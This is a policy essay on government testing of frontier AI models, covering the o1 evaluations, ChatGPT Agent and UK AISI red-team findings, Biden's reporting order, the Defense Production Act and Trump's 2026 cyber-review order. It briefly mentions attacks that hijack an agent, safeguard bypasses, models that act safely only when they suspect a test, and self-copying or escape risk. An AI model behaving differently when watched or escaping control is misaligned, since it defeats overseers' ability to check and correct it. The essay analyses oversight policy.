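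To test hacking ability, the American team used 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions. Each model got ten attempts at each challenge and could send up to 100 messages per attempt. Experts from the NSA and CISA reviewed the transcripts. o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once, compared with 35% for the next-best model, and the extra ones it solved were all in cryptography. o1's average success rate on a single attempt was 35%.

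The British team's own hacking challenges showed no such lead for o1. On tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, the best comparison model solved 46%. o1 solved 36% according to NIST's summary but 46% according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), so it either trailed or tied. In biology, o1 did about as well as the other models on research questions, and better when it had specialist software. The British institute kept its biology results private. On an American test of improving other AI models, o1 scored 48% and the best comparison model 49%.

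US AISI and UK AISI gave OpenAI their findings before the release. Neither institute reports that the company changed anything as a result, and given the scores, it had little reason to. The test is therefore poor evidence about what would happen after an alarming result. The institutes also warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. They called the findings preliminary and expected users to get more out of the model than the institutes had in the time available.

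The public learned the results of the government's tests of o1 on December 18, nearly two weeks after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its system card but left out the findings.

### Fixes that came from testing

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) provides the best evidence that voluntary testing improves products. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws. CAISI combined them with a trick that takes control of the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

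Between May and August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by trying to defeat them. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models without some of their guardrails, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed settings, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. By the end, the institute considered the safeguards much stronger.

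This is OpenAI's account of its own cooperation, and companies don't usually publicise the suggestions they ignored. But the fixes are specific, and they are more than the o1 test produced. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it ran its attack tests on the version already released. The British work continued through two product launches and wasn't tied to either. OpenAI concludes that continuing work like this can be worth more than a single evaluation before release. That is a fair point against a rule that requires only one test, though testing first might have protected people who used the flawed agent in July.

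Testers also cannot always check late fixes. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times in 2026 after the UK AISI found a way around them, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

### How much CAISI can test

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, counting $10 million a year from Congress and half of a two-year federal loan. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, so this would pay for about 43 people if the centre had no other costs, including computing time. Britain's institute has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer.

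CAISI's duties go beyond testing American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and shifted its mission towards national security and foreign AI. Its tasks now include assessing Chinese models, helping to write technical standards, and guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, according to its page at NIST. IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027.

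Under its new mission, the centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given are hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. These are the dangers that capability tests measure best. The wording covers less well a model that behaves safely when it suspects a test but might not otherwise, because that danger is hard to demonstrate in advance. The 2023 pledge had at least named self-copying and harms to society.

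CAISI's independence is a separate worry. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out on June 16, so any such order either came later or allowed that assessment.

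In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The AP story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says critics fear that officials might soften findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the President will bring the centre money and influence.

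CAISI would benefit from more influence. According to Transformer, it has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but neither the companies nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to listen to them. The companies' documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that nobody published, which would also be a problem.

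### The developers' own frameworks

Developers have also written rules for themselves, usually called safety frameworks. In a framework, a company names a level of capability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and lists the guardrails it promises to have ready before releasing a model at that level. Anthropic published the first prominent one, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds.

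Such a framework fills the biggest gap in the 2023 pledge by attaching a consequence to a bad test result. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter filters and better protection for the model's weights because tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. But the developer still chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests, decides what the results mean, and can rewrite the framework.

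Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026. Under the original policy, if its models became too dangerous for its existing guardrails, the company would stop training stronger ones until the guardrails caught up, whatever its competitors were doing. The new version dropped this commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, and it puts many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. In exchange, the company promised to publish regular risk reports.

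Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The argument has some merit, because a pause by one of several leading companies might cause very little delay overall. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt the company.

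OpenAI's safety promises, like Anthropic's, depend on its rivals. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If every framework had such a clause, the least cautious developer could cause all the others to loosen their rules. A law that applied to every developer would remove that excuse, at least within the country that passed it.

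### The argument over keeping testing voluntary

Speed is the best argument for voluntary testing. CAISI could sign agreements and start work without waiting for Congress, and it could renegotiate them when priorities changed. Ball and Frazier would also use voluntary testing to help defenders, because developers learn what a model can do weeks or months before the people who must protect hospitals and town governments from it. Under their proposal, CAISI would pass a worrying result to CISA, which could then use an existing federal fund to pay for help with emergency repairs.

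Their plan depends on trust. They warn that if CISA handles the information carelessly, developers will decide that cooperation leads to leaks. Trust may also explain the unusually deep access that OpenAI gave the British institute. A company under a legal order might hand over only what the order listed, although a well-written rule could list a lot.

Under voluntary testing, developers choose what to share and with whom. Google and Microsoft promised outside testing in July 2023, but CAISI announced no testing agreement with either of them until May 2026. Meta made the same promise but was not among the five companies with announced agreements at that point. Access within the government has also been uneven. IFP notes that CISA still didn't have Claude Mythos weeks after its release. A developer that expects a bad result can withhold its model from the testers, with no penalty beyond some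 lost goodwill.

Ball and Frazier count on the fear of bad headlines to keep companies from skipping tests. But reporters can't cover a skipped test unless someone outside the company and the government knows about it, and hardly anyone would, because the agreements are secret and CAISI no longer publishes its findings. The government could restore much of the pressure on companies without new legal power by publishing a list of the models CAISI had tested, with the dates and the number of days it had with each.

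## Biden's 2023 order: compulsory reporting of test results

Under the July 2023 pledges, companies decided how much to tell the government about their tests. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made some of this reporting compulsory. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to demand information from private companies.

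### What companies had to report

The duty applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defines this as a broadly trained model that works in many contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The model must also be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to become so. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

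The order covered a model even if its guardrails stopped users from accessing these abilities, so a company couldn't avoid reporting by training its model to refuse.

Commerce had 90 days to start requiring these companies to report, on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them against theft
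- how the model did in red-team tests, and what the company had done to improve the results or make the model more secure.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

NIST had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects, but did not have to report anything on a subject they had not tested. The four subjects were biological weapons, software flaws, the model's use of tools to affect the real or virtual world, and its ability to copy itself.

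It is less clear whether NIST's guidance would have created a duty to test. Twenty state attorneys general said in a letter that the section did require tests. Chilson (2024) quoted the letter to a House subcommittee in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. The section is worded as if companies will follow the guidance, but it only orders them to hand over results.

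Section 4.2 also did not require a model to pass any test before release. If a company's tests showed that its model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the company had to report this and describe its guardrails, but it could then release the model the same day. Officials could have used the report to pressure the company or warn other agencies, but the section gave them no power to order a fix or a delay.

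Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the DPA carries criminal penalties for noncompliance. A company that hid an alarming test result might have faced prosecution, while one that reported the result and released the model anyway would have complied fully.

The order covered earlier stages of a model's development than the pledges, which promised testing only for public releases. Because companies had to report planned training, officials could learn about a model before it existed and follow it through internal deployment. But they were entitled only to "information, reports, or records", not to the model itself. The order directed the Energy Department to build its own tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, but section 4.2 did not require developers to submit models for testing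 with them.

### Working out the compute trigger

Nobody can be sure whether a model fits the definition before testing it, so the order set a temporary threshold, based on training compute, that Commerce could later replace. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

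An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication or an addition. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small piece of data, often a short word or part of one. For each token, the model makes a prediction using about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

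| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Over the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| General | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Biological | 20 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | Yes |

The first model uses a little over a third of the compute that triggers the reporting duty. The biological model uses a thousandth of the second model's compute, but its developer still has to report it.

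A model could meet the lower trigger without meeting the order's definition. A biological model with 5 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens would also use 1.2 × 10^23 operations, but it has fewer than the "tens of billions" of parameters the definition requires and might not work in a wide range of contexts. The temporary trigger covered "any model" above the threshold, so it was safer for a company to assume it had to report. Commerce later proposed a separate survey for biological models.

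A cluster met the threshold if it had fast connections between its machines and a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, it would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs more slowly, but anyone with such a cluster could probably train a reportable model within weeks. Knowing where the clusters were would have helped officials notice a developer that had failed to report.

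### Why compute is an ageing measure of danger

Developers know the compute before training starts, and officials can check it against the number of chips and the length of the run. A compute threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford 10^26 operations. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The model threshold was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use" at the time, so the duty mostly applied to future models.

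But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, an eighth of the reporting threshold. A developer could then train a model as dangerous as the ones Biden's officials had in mind without having to report it. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would lead more and more unremarkable models to exceed the threshold.

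The training count also depends on a model's design, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model in the table used only 100 billion parameters per token, its training would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, well under the trigger. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. Both methods can make a model more capable while adding little to its training count.

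A developer could avoid the reporting requirement by ending training just short of the threshold of 10^26 operations. A trillion-parameter model crosses it at about 16.7 trillion tokens, so one trained on 16 trillion would stay below it, probably with little loss of ability.

Biden's order told Commerce to update the reporting thresholds regularly. In its 2024 proposal, the department kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models and changed only the one for computing clusters, raising the required connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. It expected that later updates might limit how many more companies the rule covered. Raising the model threshold would exempt ordinary models, but it would also let more of the efficient, dangerous ones go unreported.

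How much these errors matter depends on what crossing the compute threshold triggers. Under Biden's order, the developer of a harmless model that crossed it had to do some paperwork. If the developer had needed to wait for a licence, the same error could have delayed a useful product for months. Legislators in California and Europe have since used compute thresholds too, so the weakness has persisted beyond the order. A sounder design would use compute to decide which models need testing, then use the test results to decide what happens next.

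### The first reports and the proposed rule

Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the department's deadline. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said the department had used the DPA to "compel" developers to report information, especially about their safety tests. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose such information about future large models.

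Very little about the survey became public. The DPA bars officials from publishing what companies submit unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defense. This protects trade secrets and dangerous details, but outsiders can't tell whether any report revealed a serious problem or led a company to change a model. Much more became public about the voluntary test of OpenAI's o1 later that year.

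In September 2024 Commerce proposed to turn the one-time survey into a permanent system run by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that also handles export controls. The Bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes the earlier survey as a pilot.

Four times a year, a company would notify the Bureau if it was training a model above the trigger or planned to within six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fill gaps in an answer and seven to clarify one. After its last reportable activity, it would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report. The rule would cover American companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States, but not a foreign developer working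 entirely abroad.

Commerce presented four topics for its questions as requirements of Biden's order, but the order contains only the three listed above. The fourth, "other information" about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security, would have let officials ask about almost anything relevant. That would have helped them keep up with new dangers, but it also gave companies a reason to complain that they couldn't predict what they would have to disclose.

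The timetable was better suited to surveying the industry than to checking models before release. A company might notify the Bureau on April 15 and answer its questions by May 15. If it then tested a new model on June 1 and released it on June 10, its next notification would be due on July 15 and its answers in mid-August, about two months after the release. The Bureau could ask follow-up questions sooner, but the rule did not require a company to report test results before release.

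The reporting burden looks modest. Commerce expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work.

The department was collecting comments on the rule in October 2024, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still classed it as a proposal in mid-November. Trump revoked the order behind the rule on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting system had lasted a little under a year from the first survey, too short to show whether regular reports would have made models safer.

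### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Biden's order cited the Defense Production Act (DPA) without naming a section. The Commerce Department later relied on section 705, in Title VII. That section lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, and inspect records, premises and property, when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. It expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

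Commerce argued that its survey was such a study. It said defense manufacturers already used AI to steer aircraft, pick out signals and detect cyberattacks, and would need frontier models to stay competitive. The government had to know who was making these models, whether they were reliable enough for equipment that could kill people if it failed, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. It also wanted to know how hostile actors could use the models, so it could decide whether the defense industry needed investment to counter those uses.

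Before Commerce published this argument, the Institute for Law and AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* called the main public objections to Biden's use of the Act "legally dubious", but found the use unusual. Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, and had last surveyed American AI in 1994. Biden's order required reports indefinitely and in peacetime. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush had said that peacetime surveys of this kind would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. His remark has no legal force, but it shows that concern about the power predates the dispute over AI and extends beyond technology companies.

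Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made three objections in March 2024 testimony. He argued that the DPA exists to spur production, and that reporting duties, if anything, discourage it. He also argued that making laws is Congress's job, and that Congress was already considering dozens of AI bills. Finally, he said the DPA is an emergency power and there was no emergency, since American companies led the world in AI.

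The emergency objection is the weakest of these. Mehra (2025), another critic of Biden's order, notes in *Executive Orders on AI* that the Act's statement of policy covers defense needs in peacetime as well as in emergencies. The objection about Congress depends on the others, because if section 705 covers the survey, Congress has already given the President this power. The remaining objection concerns the Act's purpose. Chilson is right that Biden's order never mentioned a shortage of AI, and Commerce's argument about defense manufacturers appeared in the proposed rule six months after he testified. It may be a good argument, but a court could have questioned whether it was the real reason for the survey.

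Mehra, writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, accepts that section 705 is broad, but stresses that the President may use it only to administer the DPA, which is meant to ensure the supply of goods and services needed for defense. In her view, the reports would mostly have helped officials design future regulation. She also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear permission from Congress before accepting that an agency has power over a matter of great economic or political significance.

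Her objection that the order rested on concerns such as bias, fraud and lost jobs does not apply to the tests listed in section 4.2. Those concerns appear in the order's opening sections, while the tests cover biological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and self-copying. The Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, which fits at least the first two. Her appeal to economic significance is also hard to reconcile with only 5,000 hours of paperwork, although she counts delayed products as a cost too.

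Despite her criticism, she thinks courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign enemies, provided the order named specific threats and had a concrete link to defense. One of her examples of a lawful order would require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks on defense networks or critical infrastructure. If she is right, a carefully written order could go further than Biden's, which never clearly required anyone to run a test, at least for hacking.

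The doubts Ball and Frazier raised in Lawfare in May 2026 concern a more demanding duty, to hand over the model itself. The government could reply that section 705 allows it to inspect "property" as well as records, and that weights are property. But the inspection would still have to serve the purposes of the Act, which Ball and Frazier read as finding weak points in supply chains. Searching a model for dangerous abilities before its public release is a rather different purpose.

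The case for requiring reports is stronger, but section 705 is a power to gather information, so it provides no apparent basis for blocking a release.

LawAI found a theoretical route to licensing through Title I of the Act, which covers defense contracts and lets the government control the distribution of scarce goods. Officials might allocate chips only to developers that met safety conditions, or order the others to work on something else. LawAI calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act and thinks it unlikely. Its short answer is that existing laws could not support a full licensing system. It sees more promise in section 708, which protects companies from antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements with the President's approval. Rival developers could use it to agree on common safety standards, or even on a pace for larger training runs.

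### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the administration threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic remove restrictions on the Pentagon's use of its AI model Claude. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to this, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms or face the DPA.

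Rozenshtein, who analysed the threat before the deadline, thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind. He distinguishes two powers in it. The first lets the government require Anthropic to serve the Pentagon before other customers. Agencies use this power regularly, and it was not in dispute. The second lets the President make a company accept a contract and allocate its services on conditions he chooses. Presidents have hardly used this power since the Korean War, and courts have barely tested it.

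Whether the second power would have been enough depends on what the Pentagon wanted. If it wanted Claude without the contract's restrictions, it could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the service and that it sold no unrestricted version. Commerce's regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein considers the question open, though the Act's broad wording may favour the government.

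If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its trained refusals, the government's position would be weaker, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one of which a magistrate judge in New York refused. The government would have a stronger statute than it had against Apple. But it would also face the unsettled First Amendment question of whether training a model is expression. If it is, forced retraining would compel a company to express values it rejects.

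Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA didn't cover AI at all, because a president had already used the Act to collect reports on AI. Republicans had called those reporting requirements overreach, but a Republican administration was now threatening to use the same Act far more coercively.

The episode should worry people who hope to base compulsory guardrails on the DPA, because wording broad enough to let one president require guardrails may also let the next require their removal. Title I is also poorly suited to protecting the public, because it mainly gives the government power as a customer. Even if Hegseth's reading was right, it would have got the Pentagon a version of Claude on the Pentagon's terms, but would not clearly have let him stop Anthropic from selling an untested model to everybody else.

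However, a threat can work without a sound legal basis. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Similarly, a developer that calls its cooperation with safety testing voluntary may be cooperating partly because it doesn't want to find out how far the government's powers under the DPA extend.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would let presidents use the priority powers in Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. The President could still meet this condition by declaring a national emergency himself, and the limit would not apply to the Title VII power that Biden used.

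That power will expire with most of the DPA unless Congress renews it, because section 705 is not among the exceptions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The August text of a stopgap spending bill, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the stopgap became law in early September. Until the Act lapses, Commerce could probably send AI companies another survey without a new executive order, because a 2012 order already delegates the power to it.

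## Trump's June 2026 order: a voluntary 30-day review and a classified test

For more than a year after Trump revoked Biden's order, no presidential order dealt with testing frontier models before release. That changed because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

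One of these flaws was 27 years old. It was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and it let an outsider crash any machine running the system. Another was in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Anthropic reports that the model worked with almost no human direction.

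Someone who can find a software flaw can fix it or exploit it, so it matters who gets such a model first. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public and gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. The June order adopted much the same arrangement, except that the government would help choose the recipients.

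### From drug approval to a 90-day draft

On May 6, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said officials were considering an order that would allow models to be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported. Taken literally, that would be a licensing system. The technology industry and other parts of the White House objected, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

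The draft order that leaked later in May was far milder. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model up to 90 days before its wider release, according to Gizmodo, which obtained a copy. Most of the draft directed agencies to improve their own cyber defences, and it already included a disclaimer about licensing.

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 in front of leaders of the big AI companies. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already on planes to Washington, the White House called it off. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a call to the president that morning from David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar. One official said the call had "derailed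 it". *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) gives another reason, that several chief executives couldn't come. Both may have played a part.

### The objection about China

Sacks reportedly relayed a worry from some in the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement in practice, which would slow American developers and let China take the lead.

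A developer that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't, so the first to benefit from the delay might well be another American company that declined. Officials could also fall behind. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, officials would have about six models to examine at any one time if reviews took 90 days, and about two if they took 30.

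A later release may not shrink a developer's lead. While officials examine a model, the developer's staff can still use it to write code and help build the next one. The company loses up to three months of sales and customer feedback, which could hurt if it needs the money for its next training run, but its research wouldn't necessarily fall three months behind.

Frazier and Rozenshtein think the drawbacks are worth accepting, though they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree. Without the order, they think, officials would still ask for access privately, on terms that varied from case to case, and the White House would improvise rules in a panic after a serious AI-enabled attack. Trump's supporters were also divided. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had urged him to make testing compulsory, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly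 belonged to a faction that wanted the order signed.

Trump signed the order on June 2, this time without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026). It became Executive Order 14409. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable changes from the May draft, both in the section on frontier models. The period of government access was now 30 days instead of 90, and a different event marked its end.

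CSIS saw the signed order as evidence that the "accelerationists", who want as few restraints as possible on AI development, still had the upper hand. That seems fair if the alternative was Hassett's idea of approving AI models the way drugs are approved. But compared with the May draft, the accelerationists gained little beyond a shorter review window, because the draft was already voluntary.

### What section 3 sets up

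Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to complete two tasks. The Commerce Department got only a consulting role, through the head of NIST, although its testing centre, CAISI, already had agreements with developers.

Officials first had to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not otherwise define the term. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn its model's result without learning how close the model came to the threshold score or what the tasks were.

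The director of the NSA makes the decision and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The text in the Federal Register is a little unclear about which decision this is. On a strict reading, the director determines the threshold, and a later clause leaves "the Federal Government" to determine whether a particular model meets it. Most readers assume that the director does both, and that is probably how it works, since the NSA runs the test.

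The second job was to design a voluntary framework that would let developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, mainly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Just Security, a legal publication, notes that the word "voluntary" appears twice in the order, once for this framework and once for a clearinghouse on software flaws. The order doesn't apply the word to the benchmark, which fits reports that a developer can't opt out of an assessment of its model's hacking ability. But before release, the model is on the developer's own computers, and the government can hardly test it there unless the developer grants access or some other law compels it. The compulsory assessment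 is therefore easiest to carry out after release, when officials can open an account like anyone else but a warning is least useful.

### Thirty days before what?

The order counts the review period of up to 30 days back from the date on which developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many reports instead describe a review of up to 30 days before public release, including *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from a Chinese business news outlet.

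If a developer gives the government a covered model on September 1 and allows the full 30 days, trusted partners can have it from October 1. The developer can then choose any date for the public release. If the 30 days ran up to the public release instead, the public could have the model on October 1, and any earlier access for partners would have to fall within the government's 30 days.

A hospital or power company that gets a new model before the public can use it to search its own systems for flaws while most attackers still lack access. The order sets no minimum length for this early access. A developer could give partners two months or a weekend and still follow the order's timetable. This is a strange omission for a policy meant to put defenders ahead of attackers, though the secret framework may set a minimum.

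"Up to" also makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that offers three days still takes part. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, roughly twice what METR had with Mythos 5.1. That could be enough for a decent set of hacking tests if the testers have their tools ready and the developer answers questions quickly, but it would leave little time to fix a serious problem and test again. The order also doesn't specify which tests officials should run, whether they must give the developer a report, or how either side should respond to a bad report.

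### A test of hacking only

Biden's order listed biological weapons, hacking, tool use and self-copying as subjects for reported tests. Under Trump's order, only hacking ability makes a model "covered", so a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

The benchmark also doesn't measure the quality of a model's guardrails. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would get the same score with their guardrails switched off. That is defensible for a trigger, but someone should then check the guardrails before release, and the order doesn't assign anyone to do so.

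Loss of control, where a model acts against the wishes of the people running it, is a partial exception. Breaking out of a closed testing environment takes some hacking skill, so the benchmark would give officials some evidence of whether a model could do it. They would need a behaviour test to find out whether the model would try without being asked.

There are decent reasons for starting with hacking. Mythos had just made the danger concrete, the NSA knows the subject, and a tester can usually tell whether an attack worked. CAISI can also test for biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements with developers, and the order doesn't stop officials from testing a covered model for other dangers if the developer agrees. But because the order's trigger covers only hacking, it gives officials no reason to ask for a model that is dangerous only in biology.

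### What the licensing disclaimer does

Under clause 3(c), section 3 does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The fact sheet the White House issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts this with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Sacks went further, posting on X that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

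The clause only tells officials not to read a licensing power into section 3. It does not forbid them to use one they find elsewhere. The administration also gave up very little by including the clause. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing anyway, because it cites no statute that would allow it.

Section 5, the order's general provisions, preserves any authority an agency already has by law. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one such authority, its control over exports, to make Anthropic suspend access to two models. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court. If officials pressured a developer into waiting for approval, the developer could not sue them for violating clause 3(c), though it might still have a case under another law. Most executive orders contain provisions like these, so their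 presence isn't evidence of a plan. But they leave developers relying mainly on the administration's willingness to honor the disclaimer.

In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and 高 reports that officials approved the partners one by one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on June 26, argued that this and the action against Anthropic confirmed that the order had really set up involuntary licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached much the same view, as did the libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which wrote that the order might have introduced an "FDA for AI" in practice.

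A developer will think hard before refusing a request from a government that has just taken a competitor's product off the market. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that once the White House decides a model is a security risk, the company cannot realistically refuse.

Still, the system looks more like an occasional veto than licensing, and companies have to guess at its limits. A drug company that applies for approval knows roughly what it has to prove, gets a decision, and can contest a refusal. In June the two AI developers faced the delay that comes with licensing but had no published standard to meet. Nor has anyone shown that developers need permission to release models that raise no particular concern.

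### The framework that nobody published

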